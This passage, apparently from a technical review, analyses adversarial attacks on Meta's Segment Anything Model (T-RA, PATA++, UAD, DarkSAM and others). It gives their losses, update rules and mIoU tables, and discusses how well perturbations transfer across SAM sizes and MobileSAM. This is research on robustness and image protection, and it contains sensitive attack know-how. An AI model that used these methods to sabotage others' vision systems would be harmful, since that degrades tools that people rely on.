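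$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-RA}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{p}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ClipMSE}}(x+\delta,\,p)$$

The test used 200 images from SA-1B and one random click inside each rectangle, with each model's own clean mask as the reference. For comparison, Shen, Li and Wang also ran Attack-SAM on the centre of the rectangle alone. Both attacks used only SAM-B's gradients. The scores are mIoU in percent:

| Budget | S-RA on SAM-B | S-RA on SAM-H | Attack-SAM on SAM-B | Attack-SAM on SAM-H |
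|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.99 | 46.32 | 20.56 | 59.58 |
| 4/255 | 1.75 | 43.32 | 10.48 | 48.49 |
| 8/255 | 1.52 | 40.75 | 4.28 | 43.95 |
| 16/255 | 1.27 | 31.64 | 3.69 | 32.47 |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, S-RA destroyed almost all of SAM-B's masks but left about two-fifths of SAM-H's. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 helped surprisingly little, lowering SAM-H's score by less than 6 points.

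Shen, Li and Wang describe this as a lack of transferability, which is a little too strong. Every model starts at 100% in this test, so S-RA lowered SAM-H's score by 59 points. Uniform random noise of up to 10/255 caused a drop of only 13 points in the test by Han and colleagues. Much of what harms SAM-B must therefore also harm SAM-H, though less severely.

Zhang and colleagues found that a one-point attack left an overlap of 0.42 at a click they had not attacked. Here, Attack-SAM with the same budget left an overlap of only 0.04 on SAM-B at a random click in the same rectangle as the attacked point. The damage from a one-point attack is probably severe near the attacked point and fades with distance, although the two tests used different images.

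### Rescaling the image's frequencies

Shen, Li and Wang propose the transferable region attack (T-RA). It adapts a method that Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed for image classifiers in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*.

The method uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. Long and colleagues argue that different models rely on much the same parts of an image but on different frequencies. If the attacker randomly strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the source model's gradients become somewhat like those of a different model. A perturbation that works on many copies of the image altered this way should depend less on any one model.

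T-RA makes each altered copy as follows:

$$\mathrm{ST}(x)=\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\eta)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is normally distributed noise, and $M$ holds one random factor between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$ for each coefficient. The symbol $\odot$ means that each coefficient is multiplied by its own factor. With $\rho=0.1$, a coefficient of 200 ends up between 180 and 220, ignoring the noise. The inverse transform then turns the coefficients back into an image, with every object still in its place.

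At each PGD step, T-RA makes $K$ copies, adds the current perturbation to each, and averages the resulting steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta-\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-RA}}\big(\mathrm{ST}_k(x)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

The published pseudocode has a plus sign before the sum, presumably by mistake, since the attack has to lower this loss. The attack then clips the perturbation to the budget, as usual.

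Suppose there are ten copies and the step size is two levels. If all ten gradients point towards raising a colour value, it rises by two levels. If seven point towards raising it and three towards lowering it, it rises by only 0.8 levels. The perturbation therefore grows fastest where the copies' gradients point the same way. Long and colleagues average the gradients first and then take the sign, so the colour value would move by the full two levels in either case.

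On SAM-H, the difference was large (mIoU in percent):

| Budget | S-RA | T-RA, ρ = 0.1 | T-RA, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.32 | 45.01 | 54.91 |
| 4/255 | 43.32 | 17.70 | 31.15 |
| 8/255 | 40.75 | 9.34 | 9.84 |
| 16/255 | 31.64 | 11.43 | 10.16 |

SAM-L was easier to damage. With ρ = 0.1, T-RA left 13.37% of its masks at 4/255 and 4.40% at 8/255. At 2/255, however, T-RA hardly improved on S-RA, and with the stronger rescaling it did worse.

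The test of different values of ρ makes it doubtful that rescaling explains the improvement. Shen, Li and Wang ran it on SAM-H with a budget of 4/255:

| ρ | mIoU (%) | Points below S-RA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.32 | 24.0 |
| 0.05 | 18.31 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.70 | 25.6 |
| 0.2 | 22.98 | 20.3 |
| 0.3 | 30.51 | 12.8 |

With ρ = 0.01, no coefficient changes by more than 1%, so there is almost no rescaling. Yet the score was 24 points lower than with S-RA and within 2 points of the best setting. Most of the gain at this budget must therefore come from something else, most likely the random noise, which T-RA adds whatever the value of ρ, and the averaging over copies. In tests on classifiers, Long and colleagues found that the noise and the rescaling each improved transfer. Running T-RA on SAM with ρ = 0, with and without the noise, would separate these effects.

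Classifiers also tolerate much stronger rescaling. Long and colleagues got their best results with ρ = 0.5, but on SAM even 0.3 was too high at 4/255. Changes to texture and edges may noticeably shift a mask's outline without changing the class label. If so, strong rescaling would give SAM gradients for a rather different task.

The density of the grid matters less. In a rectangle of 350 by 350 pixels, a spacing of 50 pixels gives 49 points, and a spacing of 80 gives 16. At a budget of 8/255, T-RA reduced the score to 8.97% with 49 points and to 12.69% with 16, a difference of less than 4 percentage points.

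Shen, Li and Wang also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's public SAM demo. Some clicks in the attacked rectangle returned damaged masks, but others did not. The researchers suspect that the service processes images before segmenting them or has other countermeasures. They give no scores for this test, so it shows only that a perturbation made with SAM-B can sometimes still work after being uploaded to a real service. *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (2024) later used regions differently, breaking up large segments and expanding small ones, and also claims high success rates in the black-box setting.

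### Making the perturbed image's features dominant

T-RA attacks the mask decoder's output for clicks in one region. Zheng and colleagues attack the image encoder instead. They wanted to make PATA, which pulls an image's embedding towards that of a second photograph, work on larger models. Here a higher score means a stronger attack, because the score measures overlap with the masks the attacker wants.

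Zheng and colleagues suspected that PATA transfers poorly because the features it creates are weak. To measure their strength, they add the perturbed image to an unrelated "competition" image and compare the embedding of the sum with the embeddings of its two parts. The feature dominance is:

$$fd=\cos(f_{\text{adv}},f_{\text{mix}})-\cos(f_{\text{com}},f_{\text{mix}})$$

The three embeddings are those of the perturbed image, the competition image and their sum. If the sum's embedding has a similarity of 0.75 to that of the perturbed image and 0.60 to that of the competition image, the dominance is their difference, 0.15, and the perturbed image contributes more to the sum's embedding. Before the attack, both images are ordinary photographs, so the average dominance is about zero. Zheng and colleagues found that dominance fell as PATA ran. More steps bring the perturbed image's embedding closer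 to the target but also make it easier for another image to dominate.

PATA+ adds a term to the loss that rewards dominance. In its first form, this required many competition images at every step, which multiplied the computation. PATA++ uses one competition image per step and crops it at random from the image under attack, so the attacker needs no other photographs. With perturbations from SAM-B at 8/255, the overlap with the wanted masks, in percent, was:

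| Victim | PATA | PATA+ | PATA++ | PATA++ with gradient smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-L | 26.36 | 29.46 | 30.92 | 33.53 |
| SAM-H | 22.78 | 25.91 | 26.58 | 30.16 |

Gradient smoothing, known as TI-FGSM, blends the gradient at each pixel with those of its neighbours before the step.

The improvement is consistent but small. PATA scored 75.71% on SAM-B, so the dominance term recovered less than a tenth of the drop in score from SAM-B to either larger model. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 helped more than the dominance term did, raising PATA++ to 41.73% on SAM-L and 35.17% on SAM-H.

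Part of the overlap may also be accidental, because masks from two different photographs both tend to contain the clicked point and so overlap somewhat even without an attack. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much. When they made the dominance term ten times as heavy, the scores fell to 14.24% and 13.33%, which may be close to that baseline. The drop also shows that dominance alone is not enough, because the features must still resemble those of the target.

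Lu and colleagues found that the dominance term didn't help when the goal was to ruin masks rather than replace them. AA, which pulls features towards another image without the term, left 70.70% of SAM-L's overlap with the annotated masks, while PATA++, which includes it, left 71.02%. The term seems to make SAM-L match the attacker's chosen mask slightly better without making the original mask any worse.

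### Pulling the embedding towards a deformed copy

PATA's target is a randomly chosen photograph, which may be very hard to reach within the perturbation budget or may happen to have objects in much the same places as the original. Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), an attack by Lu and colleagues, instead computes a suitable target for each image. It first distorts the photograph heavily, without limiting how visible the changes are. It then looks for a small perturbation that makes SAM's encoder represent the original photograph like the distorted one.

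The first stage uses a flow field, which gives every pixel a direction and a distance to move. A vector of (12, 3) moves a pixel 12 columns across and 3 rows down, and interpolation takes care of fractional moves. Because the whole operation is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust all the vectors to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_D+\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda_F\mathcal{L}_F$$

The deformation loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the structural similarity between the deformed image $\hat{I}$ and the original $I$. Lowering it changes shapes and outlines. With a single flow field, this loss quickly reached zero and the deformation stopped, so Lu and colleagues optimize several fields at once and combine patches from the results.

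The control loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ penalizes vectors that differ from their neighbours or from the average. Pieces of the picture therefore shift and bend as wholes, so a patch of fur still looks like fur. Without this loss, the deformation becomes so irregular that the patches no longer contain recognizable shapes.

The fidelity loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ steers the deformation towards targets that a small perturbation can approximate. At every deformation step, UAD runs a trial attack of four PGD steps that pulls the original image's embedding towards the current target. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity that this trial achieves. Running 40 steps in each trial worked only marginally better than four.

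After 40 deformation steps, the target is fixed. The second stage then runs 40 PGD steps to find the perturbation $r$:

$$\min_{r}\ \mathcal{L}_F(\hat{I},\,I+r)-\mathcal{L}_F(I,\,I+r)$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards the deformed image's embedding, and the second pushes it away from the original's. The pseudocode in the appendix omits the second term, so it's unclear which version produced the published scores.

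The example images suggest that the deformation guides the masks. In a picture of a statue, FastSAM responded to the text prompt "Marble" by marking an area that was background in the original but contained part of the statue in the deformed copy.

### UAD's scores on the larger models

Lu and colleagues computed all their perturbations on SAM-B at 8/255 and tested them on 98,875 masks in 1,000 images, with varied points and boxes. The first three columns give mIoU in percent, and the last gives the share of masks with an IoU below 10%:

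| Attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | ASR@10 on SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many points | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 3.51 |
| TAP | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 5.31 |
| ILPD | 63.21 | 75.17 | 77.52 | 5.18 |
| AA | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 7.39 |
| PATA | 61.36 | 70.81 | 73.07 | 7.30 |
| PATA++ | 61.54 | 71.02 | 73.16 | 7.22 |
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 10.23 |

UAD did the most damage to every model, but about 77% of SAM-H's masks still had an IoU of at least 50%. Someone with SAM-H could therefore still cut out most objects from images protected with UAD. T-RA's scores are much lower, but they come from a test that used only clicks, all inside one rectangle, so they don't show that T-RA is the stronger attack.

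UAD also uses more computation than the other methods in this comparison, because its trial attacks add 160 PGD steps to the 40 that every method runs at the end. Lu and colleagues don't report whether the other attacks would improve with the same total number of steps.

Without clean scores, the table doesn't directly show how much of each attack's effect carries over. A rough estimate is possible from SAM-B's clean scores on SA-1B in the DarkSAM tests, 77.21% with points and 89.41% with boxes. With five points and three boxes per mask, as in Lu and colleagues' test, the average would be about 82%. Assuming the same starting score for SAM-H gives these losses, in points:

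| Attack | Loss on SAM-B | Loss on SAM-H | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many points | 13.9 | 3.3 | 24% |
| TAP | 18.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| ILPD | 18.8 | 4.5 | 24% |
| AA | 20.9 | 9.1 | 44% |
| PATA++ | 20.5 | 8.8 | 43% |
| UAD | 30.5 | 13.0 | 43% |

The percentages would change with a different clean score, but the attacks would still form the same two groups if SAM-H started at 80% or 85%. Attacks that pull towards another image keep a larger share of their effect when transferred than the rest do. UAD keeps no larger a share than AA, which aims at another photograph. UAD's deformed target seems to strengthen the attack on every model, including the source, without making it transfer better.

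### Towards a natural image or away from the original

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to the direction in which an attack moves the embedding. They argue that a classifier organizes features by class, so almost any move away from the original leads towards another class. SAM does not learn classes, so a move away from the original may affect only the source model and act as random noise in another. A move towards a natural image leads to features that every model trained on such images should recognize.

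They tested this by comparing embeddings before and after two attacks on 100 images. TAP, which pushes features away from their clean values, changed the source model's embedding but barely changed the victim's. AA changed both by similar amounts. The mIoU scores are consistent with this. AA beat TAP by 2.4 points on SAM-B and by about 4.5 on SAM-L and SAM-H, so its advantage grew when the model changed. TAP lowered mIoU on SAM-H by an estimated 5 points, not far above the roughly 2 points that random noise of this strength would probably cause.

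*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* provides independent support by testing an attack on SAM's encoder against models that developers had fine-tuned for other tasks. On a model that detects shadows, the error rate was about 1.0 without an attack, 6.0 with a version of the attack that lacked a natural target, and 11.5 after adding a pull towards the average embedding of 40 photographs from SA-1B. The fine-tuned models are adapted copies of SAM rather than larger models, but the pull helped the attack work on a model whose gradients it had not used.

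That average isn't the embedding of any real photograph, however, and UAD's target is a collage of warped patches rather than an ordinary picture. AA's intact photographs and UAD's collages carry over in about equal shares, whereas the photographs should do better if resemblance to a natural image were all that mattered. A looser version of the explanation fits better, in which the target's embedding has to lie within the range that the models normally produce.

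Pulling towards a natural image is one way to improve transfer, but it can't be the only one, because T-RA left only 9% of SAM-H's masks while using no target image and working through the decoder. Lu and colleagues also report that UAD failed on SEEM, which was trained with category labels. They attribute this to SEEM's different features, which limits the claim to models that learned a similar task.

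Comparing TAP with AA doesn't isolate the effect of direction either, because the two methods may differ in other ways. A better experiment would use the same distance measure in both directions and add a third attack that pulls towards an unnatural target, such as the embedding of pure noise. If that attack transferred as well as AA, having a fixed target would matter more than having a natural one.

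### Momentum and input diversity

Two standard techniques for classifiers might seem an easy way to improve all of these attacks. Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step, which keeps the attack from changing direction too readily. Input diversity resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. Lu and colleagues added both to UAD, again with SAM-B as the source model:

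| Attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 |
| UAD with momentum | 55.99 | 67.79 | 69.62 |
| UAD with input diversity | 56.74 | 70.19 | 71.25 |
| UAD with both | 56.49 | 67.94 | 69.26 |

Neither momentum nor input diversity, alone or combined, lowered the mIoU on SAM-L or SAM-H. Momentum raised it slightly, by 1.7 points on SAM-L and 0.7 on SAM-H. Input diversity weakened the attack more, raising the mIoU by about 4 points on SAM-L and 2 on SAM-H.

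Zheng and colleagues similarly found that momentum weakened PATA, lowering its overlap with the target masks from 26.36% to 22.77% on SAM-L and from 22.78% to 20.97% on SAM-H. Momentum also lowered feature dominance, which may explain the drop. With PATA++, whose loss already rewards dominance, momentum lowered the overlap by only about 0.4 points.

By contrast, when Long and colleagues computed their frequency attack on one classifier and tested it on another with a very different architecture, adding momentum raised the success rate from 50.3% to 81.0%. The difference may be partly because the attacks on SAM's encoder aim at one exact embedding, while an attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label. Momentum can make an attack overshoot an exact target, but an attack that goes well past a class boundary usually still produces a wrong label.

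Input diversity is a problem with SAM because SAM's embedding is a grid tied to positions in the image, and UAD compares the perturbed image, position by position, with its target. If the attacker shrinks the perturbed image and moves it within the frame, a dog's features end up in different cells from those in the target. Zheng and colleagues did not test input diversity because resizing changes the size of this grid and would require adapting the encoder's position codes.

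T-RA also alters the image before each gradient, but its noise and rescaling leave every object in place. That could explain why random copies helped T-RA so much but hurt UAD. Adding T-RA's copies to UAD would be a simple test, since they would not disturb the alignment with the target.

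## Does the size of the source model matter

An attacker who can download every version of SAM must choose which one to compute the perturbation on. SAM-B needs the least computation of the three original sizes. SAM-H has about seven times as many parameters, so it is worth the extra computation only if its perturbations do more damage to other models. Lu and colleagues tested whether they do in 2024 with UAD, their attack that moves an image's embedding towards that of a deformed copy.

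### Every source against every victim

They computed perturbations on each size of SAM and tested each set on all three sizes and on FastSAM. The budget was 8/255. The scores are mIoU with the annotated masks, in percent:

| Source model | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |
| SAM-L | 61.67 | 55.41 | 68.98 | 31.27 |
| SAM-H | 61.06 | 63.92 | 63.31 | 30.60 |

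Each size of SAM scores lowest under the attack computed on that same model. Under the next most damaging source, the score is about 10 points higher on SAM-B, 9 on SAM-L and 6 on SAM-H. Lu and colleagues call this overfitting to the source model, meaning that part of the perturbation exploits details that the other models don't share.

SAM-H also resists the attack computed from its own gradients. Its score of 63.31% under that attack is higher than SAM-B's score under any of the three attacks. Only 25.9% of SAM-H's masks fell below an IoU of 50%, slightly more than the 23.4% that did when the perturbation came from SAM-B.

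The same is true of SAM-L, although its mean score fell much further. Using SAM-L instead of SAM-B as the source lowered SAM-L's mIoU by almost 11 points, but the share of masks below 50% rose only from 26.4% to 28.5%. The masks that stayed above 50% were also worse on average. Calculations from the published rates put their mean at no less than 78.5% under the attack from SAM-B and no more than 77.5% under the attack from SAM-L.

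SAM-H's resistance is probably specific to UAD and this test. At the same budget, the white-box attacks of Qiao and colleagues and of Croce and Hein each cut SAM-H's score by more than 85%. UAD's 40 steps towards its final target may be too few to bring a large encoder's embedding close to it, but this is a guess that a longer run on SAM-H would test.

### Whether large sources transfer better

Lu and colleagues describe, without citing a source, an older expectation that perturbations from high-capacity networks transfer well to smaller networks, while those from small networks have little success against larger ones. Their results seem at first to confirm it. The attack from SAM-H leaves SAM-B at 61.06%, while the attack from SAM-B leaves SAM-H at 68.96%. The other two pairs show the same pattern.

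However, reversing a pair changes the victim as well as the source, and SAM-B is easier to damage whatever the source. Source size has a much weaker effect when the victim stays the same. On SAM-B, attacks from SAM-L and SAM-H differ by only 0.6 points. On SAM-H, attacks from SAM-B and SAM-L differ by 0.02 points, although SAM-L has more than three times as many parameters as SAM-B. On FastSAM, the smallest source does the most damage.

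A larger source model had a sizeable advantage only on SAM-L, where the attack from SAM-H lowered the score about 2 points more than the attack from SAM-B did. But the attack from SAM-B pushed more of SAM-L's masks below 50% (26.4% against 24.3%).

It also helps to compare each transfer attack with what UAD can do to the same victim in a white-box attack. With the earlier estimate of 82% as every model's clean score, the losses in points are:

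| Source model | Loss on SAM-B | Loss on SAM-L | Loss on SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 30.5 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| SAM-L | 20.3 | 26.6 | 13.0 |
| SAM-H | 20.9 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

On SAM-H, an attack from either smaller model lowers the score by 13.0 points, which is 70% of the 18.7-point drop from SAM-H's own attack. The shares for attacks from the other two models are 67% and 69% on SAM-B, and 60% and 68% on SAM-L. Changing the assumed clean score to 80% or 85% moves these shares by about four points at most. A perturbation from another size of SAM thus does roughly two-thirds of the damage of a white-box attack, whether it comes from a larger or a smaller model. For UAD, large source models seem to produce stronger attacks mostly because the small models they are tested on are easier to damage.

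### Two source models at once

The older research also suggested computing one perturbation on several models together (an ensemble), because a change that harms all of them should depend less on the details of any one. Lu and colleagues combined SAM-B and SAM-L but left out SAM-H because it needed too much graphics memory.

| Victim | From SAM-B alone | From SAM-B and SAM-L | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
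| SAM-B | 51.53 | 50.54 | −1.0 |
| SAM-L | 66.07 | 59.67 | −6.4 |
| SAM-H | 68.96 | 68.35 | −0.6 |
| FastSAM | 28.83 | 27.36 | −1.5 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the ensemble beats SAM-B alone by a considerable margin. Most of that margin is on SAM-L, which the ensemble uses as a source, so it isn't a gain in transfer. On the two models whose gradients the attack did not use, computing gradients through a second, much larger encoder lowered the score by only 0.6 and 1.5 points. The share of SAM-H's masks below 10% rose only from 10.2% to 11.4%.

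SAM-B and SAM-L have the same design and training data, so using both may add little over using one. Pairing one of them with a model that has a different encoder might help more.

### Transfer between SAM-B and SAM-L in DarkSAM

Zhou and colleagues tested whether DarkSAM, their universal perturbation, transfers between SAM-B and SAM-L. They computed perturbations on ADE20K images with each model and applied them to the other, using clicks as prompts and a budget of 10/255. In the published pictures, the perturbations spoil the masks in both directions.

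DarkSAM gives no scores for this test, so the test can't show which direction of transfer works better or how often either fails. DarkSAM's white-box attack is weaker on SAM-L than on SAM-B, which the paper attributes to SAM-L's more intricate architecture. The UAD results put the two models in the same order. A fair comparison of the two directions would therefore have to account for SAM-L being harder to attack, as with UAD.

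### Backbones of different sizes in DarkLLM

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. The attacker types an instruction, such as a request to make a segmentation model fail. A language model with about a billion parameters turns the instruction into a vector, and a second network turns the vector into a perturbation. Neither network receives the image, so the perturbation is universal. The source models for segmentation during training were SAM-B and the much smaller MobileSAM.

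The attack tries to make SAM mark every pixel as background for a mixture of points and boxes. Sun and colleagues use binary cross-entropy (BCE), which for an output $y$ and the target "background" is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}=\log(1+e^{y}),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}}{dy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

The slope of the binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss is almost 1 for outputs of 6 and 30, and almost 0 for an output of −8. Mean squared error with a target of −10 has slopes of 32, 80 and 4 at the same outputs, so it gives the most weight to the pixels with the most extreme values. Sun and colleagues argue that such values are peculiar to each encoder, and that a loss which depends on them ties the perturbation to the source model. In their tests, attacks using BCE transferred to SAM-H clearly better than attacks using mean squared error.

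BCE also beat absolute error, which pushes equally hard on every output above its target, so equal weighting can't fully explain BCE's advantage. Absolute error and mean squared error both pull an output back up once it has passed the target, while BCE and ClipMSE do not. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* used ClipMSE in its T-RA attack, which transferred well to SAM-H. Mean squared error, the loss that Sun and colleagues blame, can therefore work across encoders when it is clipped and combined with suitable changes to the image.

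The table gives mIoU in percent before and after the attack, at a budget of 10/255:

| Victim | Prompt | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B (a source) | Point | 50.3 → 2.9 | 44.9 → 3.5 | 38.0 → 0.4 |
| SAM-L | Point | 53.3 → 18.8 | 48.1 → 22.0 | 40.0 → 18.6 |
| SAM-H | Point | 53.6 → 21.5 | 48.5 → 24.3 | 39.7 → 19.2 |
| SAM-B (a source) | Box | 72.8 → 27.4 | 71.4 → 30.5 | 61.2 → 30.2 |
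| SAM-L | Box | 73.9 → 48.4 | 73.0 → 55.5 | 61.6 → 44.9 |
| SAM-H | Box | 74.5 → 46.9 | 73.2 → 55.1 | 61.5 → 43.4 |

The attack does 13 to 23 points less damage to SAM-L than to SAM-B. SAM-H is twice the size of SAM-L, but the damage to the two differs by less than 3 points, and with box prompts SAM-H loses slightly more. Whether the attacker used the victim's own encoder matters most. HQ-SAM-B, whose encoder has the same design as SAM-B's, fell from 46.0% to 4.5% on ADE20K with point prompts, much like SAM-B.

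The attack caused a loss on SAM-H that was 54% to 68% of the loss on SAM-B with point prompts, and 44% to 61% with box prompts. In some of the published examples where the attack failed, SAM-H kept its mask when the user drew a box around an object of one colour, such as an orange.

Sun and colleagues also tested UAD and DarkSAM attacks computed on SAM-B, at the same budget. With point prompts, UAD lowered SAM-H's score by 5.6 points on ADE20K, 3.9 on COCO and 23.7 on Cityscapes. DarkSAM made with point prompts changed the score by about 1 point or less on all three datasets. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' pictures of successful transfer between SAM-B and SAM-L.

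The DarkSAM result is hard to trust because the perturbation was also weak on its own source model, lowering SAM-B's score on ADE20K only from 50.3% to 43.2%. Zhou and colleagues reported a fall from 65.39% to 0.24% with the same source model, training dataset, prompt type and budget. The clean scores also differ, so the two teams tested differently, but that hardly explains such a large gap. The implementations may differ too, for instance in how they fit one fixed perturbation to images of different shapes. Until someone finds the cause, the result is weak evidence of how DarkSAM transfers.

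### Why one attack leaves 9% and another 69%

Two papers from 2024 give opposite impressions of how well an attack on SAM-B works against SAM-H. At a budget of 8/255, T-RA left an mIoU of 9.34% and UAD left 68.96%. Both teams used images from SA-1B, but their tests had little else in common:

| | T-RA | UAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mask | SAM-H's own clean mask | Annotated mask |
| Prompts | One random click per image | Five points and three boxes per mask |
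| Tested area | A rectangle covering one ninth of the image | The whole image |
| Sample | 200 random images | First 1,000 images, with 98,875 masks |
| Attack steps | Not reported | 40, plus 160 in trial attacks |

Neither team ran the other's test, so the effects of these documented differences have not been measured directly. The published numbers still put limits on some of those effects.

The choice of reference mask probably explains little of the gap between T-RA's and UAD's results. SAM-H starts at 100% in T-RA's test and at perhaps 82% in UAD's, yet it finishes far lower under T-RA. T-RA removed about 91% of the starting score and UAD about 16%. The choice of reference could still lower SAM-H's score under T-RA somewhat, because T-RA's test uses SAM's own clean mask as the reference and so counts a switch from one reasonable mask to another as damage.

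Boxes explain at most part of the gap. If every box in UAD's test had still given a perfect mask and all eight prompts counted equally, the points would have averaged about 50%. If Lu and colleagues instead gave points and boxes equal weight, the points would have averaged about 38%. Both figures are far above 9%, and the true average for points was probably higher, because real boxes would not all have scored 100%.

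The size of the attacked area is a more likely cause. T-RA can change pixels anywhere in the image to spoil the masks for clicks in one rectangle, while UAD has to spread the same budget over about 99 masks per image, many of which need different changes.

Both teams also ran Attack-SAM as a baseline, and the results support this. Computed on SAM-B, it left SAM-H at 43.95% in T-RA's test and 78.71% in UAD's, so about 35 of the 60 points between T-RA and UAD also appear with an attack that neither team designed. The two versions of Attack-SAM were not identical, but they differed in the same way, with a small target in one and a large target in the other. Shen, Li and Wang aimed at the centre of the rectangle, while Lu and colleagues aimed at many points across the image.

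The choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error for 200 scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 9.34 can't exceed about 2 points. The masks do differ in size, because a random click usually lands on something large, while Lu and colleagues give small annotated masks the same weight as large ones. In Huang and colleagues' earlier tests, PGD harmed small objects more than large ones, which suggests that the difference in mask size should lower UAD's score.

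The number of steps is unknown. T-RA also averages over several altered copies of the image at each step, so it could use much more computation even with the same number of steps. The extra computation may explain some of T-RA's strength, but the published settings aren't enough to estimate how much.

The remaining 25 points could come from the methods. T-RA improved on Attack-SAM by 35 points in its own test, while UAD improved on Attack-SAM by 10. T-RA isn't necessarily the better attack, because gaining 35 points in one rectangle may be easier than gaining 10 across a whole picture. Both teams have released their code, so running UAD on the clicks in the rectangle and T-RA on all the annotated masks would show which attack is better.

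For now, T-RA's 9% is the relevant score for someone who wants to hide one object in a known part of an image from users who click on it. An artist who wants to stop every possible cut-out, including those made with boxes, should expect a score closer to UAD's 69%.

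## MobileSAM and other small variants as source and victim

MobileSAM is much smaller than SAM-B, the smallest of the three original models. Its image encoder has about 6 million parameters, compared with 86 million for SAM-B and 632 million for SAM-H. If perturbations computed on MobileSAM also ruined SAM-H's masks, anyone with one ordinary graphics card could produce them quickly. A small source may still work well. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024), the smallest source gave the strongest transfer. The main attack left SAM-H with an mIoU of 15.4% when computed on SAM-B and 28.7% when computed on SAM-L.

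A limited search of research papers found no scores for an attack computed on MobileSAM alone and tested on SAM-B, SAM-L, SAM-H or SAM 2. Researchers have measured how MobileSAM performs under attacks computed on SAM-B and how it fails under attacks apparently computed on MobileSAM itself, but these results don't show how well attacks transfer from MobileSAM to those other models.

### How MobileSAM imitates SAM-H

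In *Faster Segment Anything*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a version of SAM that could run on phones. Training SAM-H had taken Meta 68 hours on 256 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), so most researchers could not train a new small SAM the same way. The team instead used knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one.

The obvious approach is to compare the masks of the two models. This was difficult even with a frozen copy of SAM's mask decoder, because each training step uses a random prompt and so asks something different of the encoder. Attackers who optimize through the decoder for many clicks at once have a similar problem. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore left the decoder out of training and matched the embeddings directly:

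$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \|f_\theta(x_i)-f_H(x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $f_H$ is SAM-H's encoder, $f_\theta$ is the small encoder with weights $\theta$, and each $x_i$ is a training photograph. The small encoder is a TinyViT, which has one stage of convolutions followed by three stages of transformer blocks. A TinyViT normally reduces its feature grid further than SAM does, so this one omits the last reduction to match SAM's grid. Training used 1% of SA-1B and took less than a day on a single GPU.

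MobileSAM's new encoder works with SAM-H's 3.876-million-parameter mask decoder, which Zhang, Han and colleagues reused without retraining. Zheng and colleagues note that SAM-B's decoder has the same design as SAM-H's but different weights. MobileSAM is therefore more closely related to SAM-H than SAM-B is, although it is far smaller.

MobileSAM imitates SAM-H well but not exactly. Given the same click, its masks had an mIoU of 0.71 to 0.74 with SAM-H's. In a separate test on 200 samples, SAM-B's masks had an mIoU of 0.72 with SAM-H's, so MobileSAM's masks are no closer to SAM-H's than SAM-B's are. Ambiguous clicks probably cause some of the disagreement in both tests, since two models can segment different but reasonable objects from the same click.

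*TinySAM* (2023) warns that MobileSAM could perform considerably worse because it was trained only to match embeddings, without masks. Sun and colleagues repeat this concern in their survey. The clean scores that Zhou and colleagues measured for DarkSAM show little sign of such a loss, with MobileSAM and SAM-B within two points of each other on all four datasets for both point and box prompts.

### What a smaller encoder saves

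On one GPU, SAM-H's encoder took 452 milliseconds per image and MobileSAM's took 8, which is about 56 times faster. *SAM-Lightening* (2024) reports that the encoder takes up 98.3% of SAM's processing time, so replacing it with a much faster one removes nearly all of that time.

These times are for segmenting an image. A PGD attack step also needs a backward pass, which as a rule of thumb takes about twice as long as the forward pass. On that assumption, the encoder's part of a 40-step attack would take about 54 seconds on SAM-H and one second on MobileSAM. The actual speedup depends on the hardware and software. In the survey's timings of the complete models, SAM-H takes only 15 times as long as MobileSAM.

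Most attackers already use SAM-B instead of SAM-H, so MobileSAM would save them less time, though its encoder still has only one-fifteenth of SAM-B's parameters. An attacker could use the saved time for more steps, or for more altered copies of the image at each step, as T-RA requires. MobileSAM would also add very little to an ensemble's memory use, whereas Lu and colleagues couldn't add SAM-H to theirs because it needed too much memory.

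### Why transfer to SAM-H could go either way

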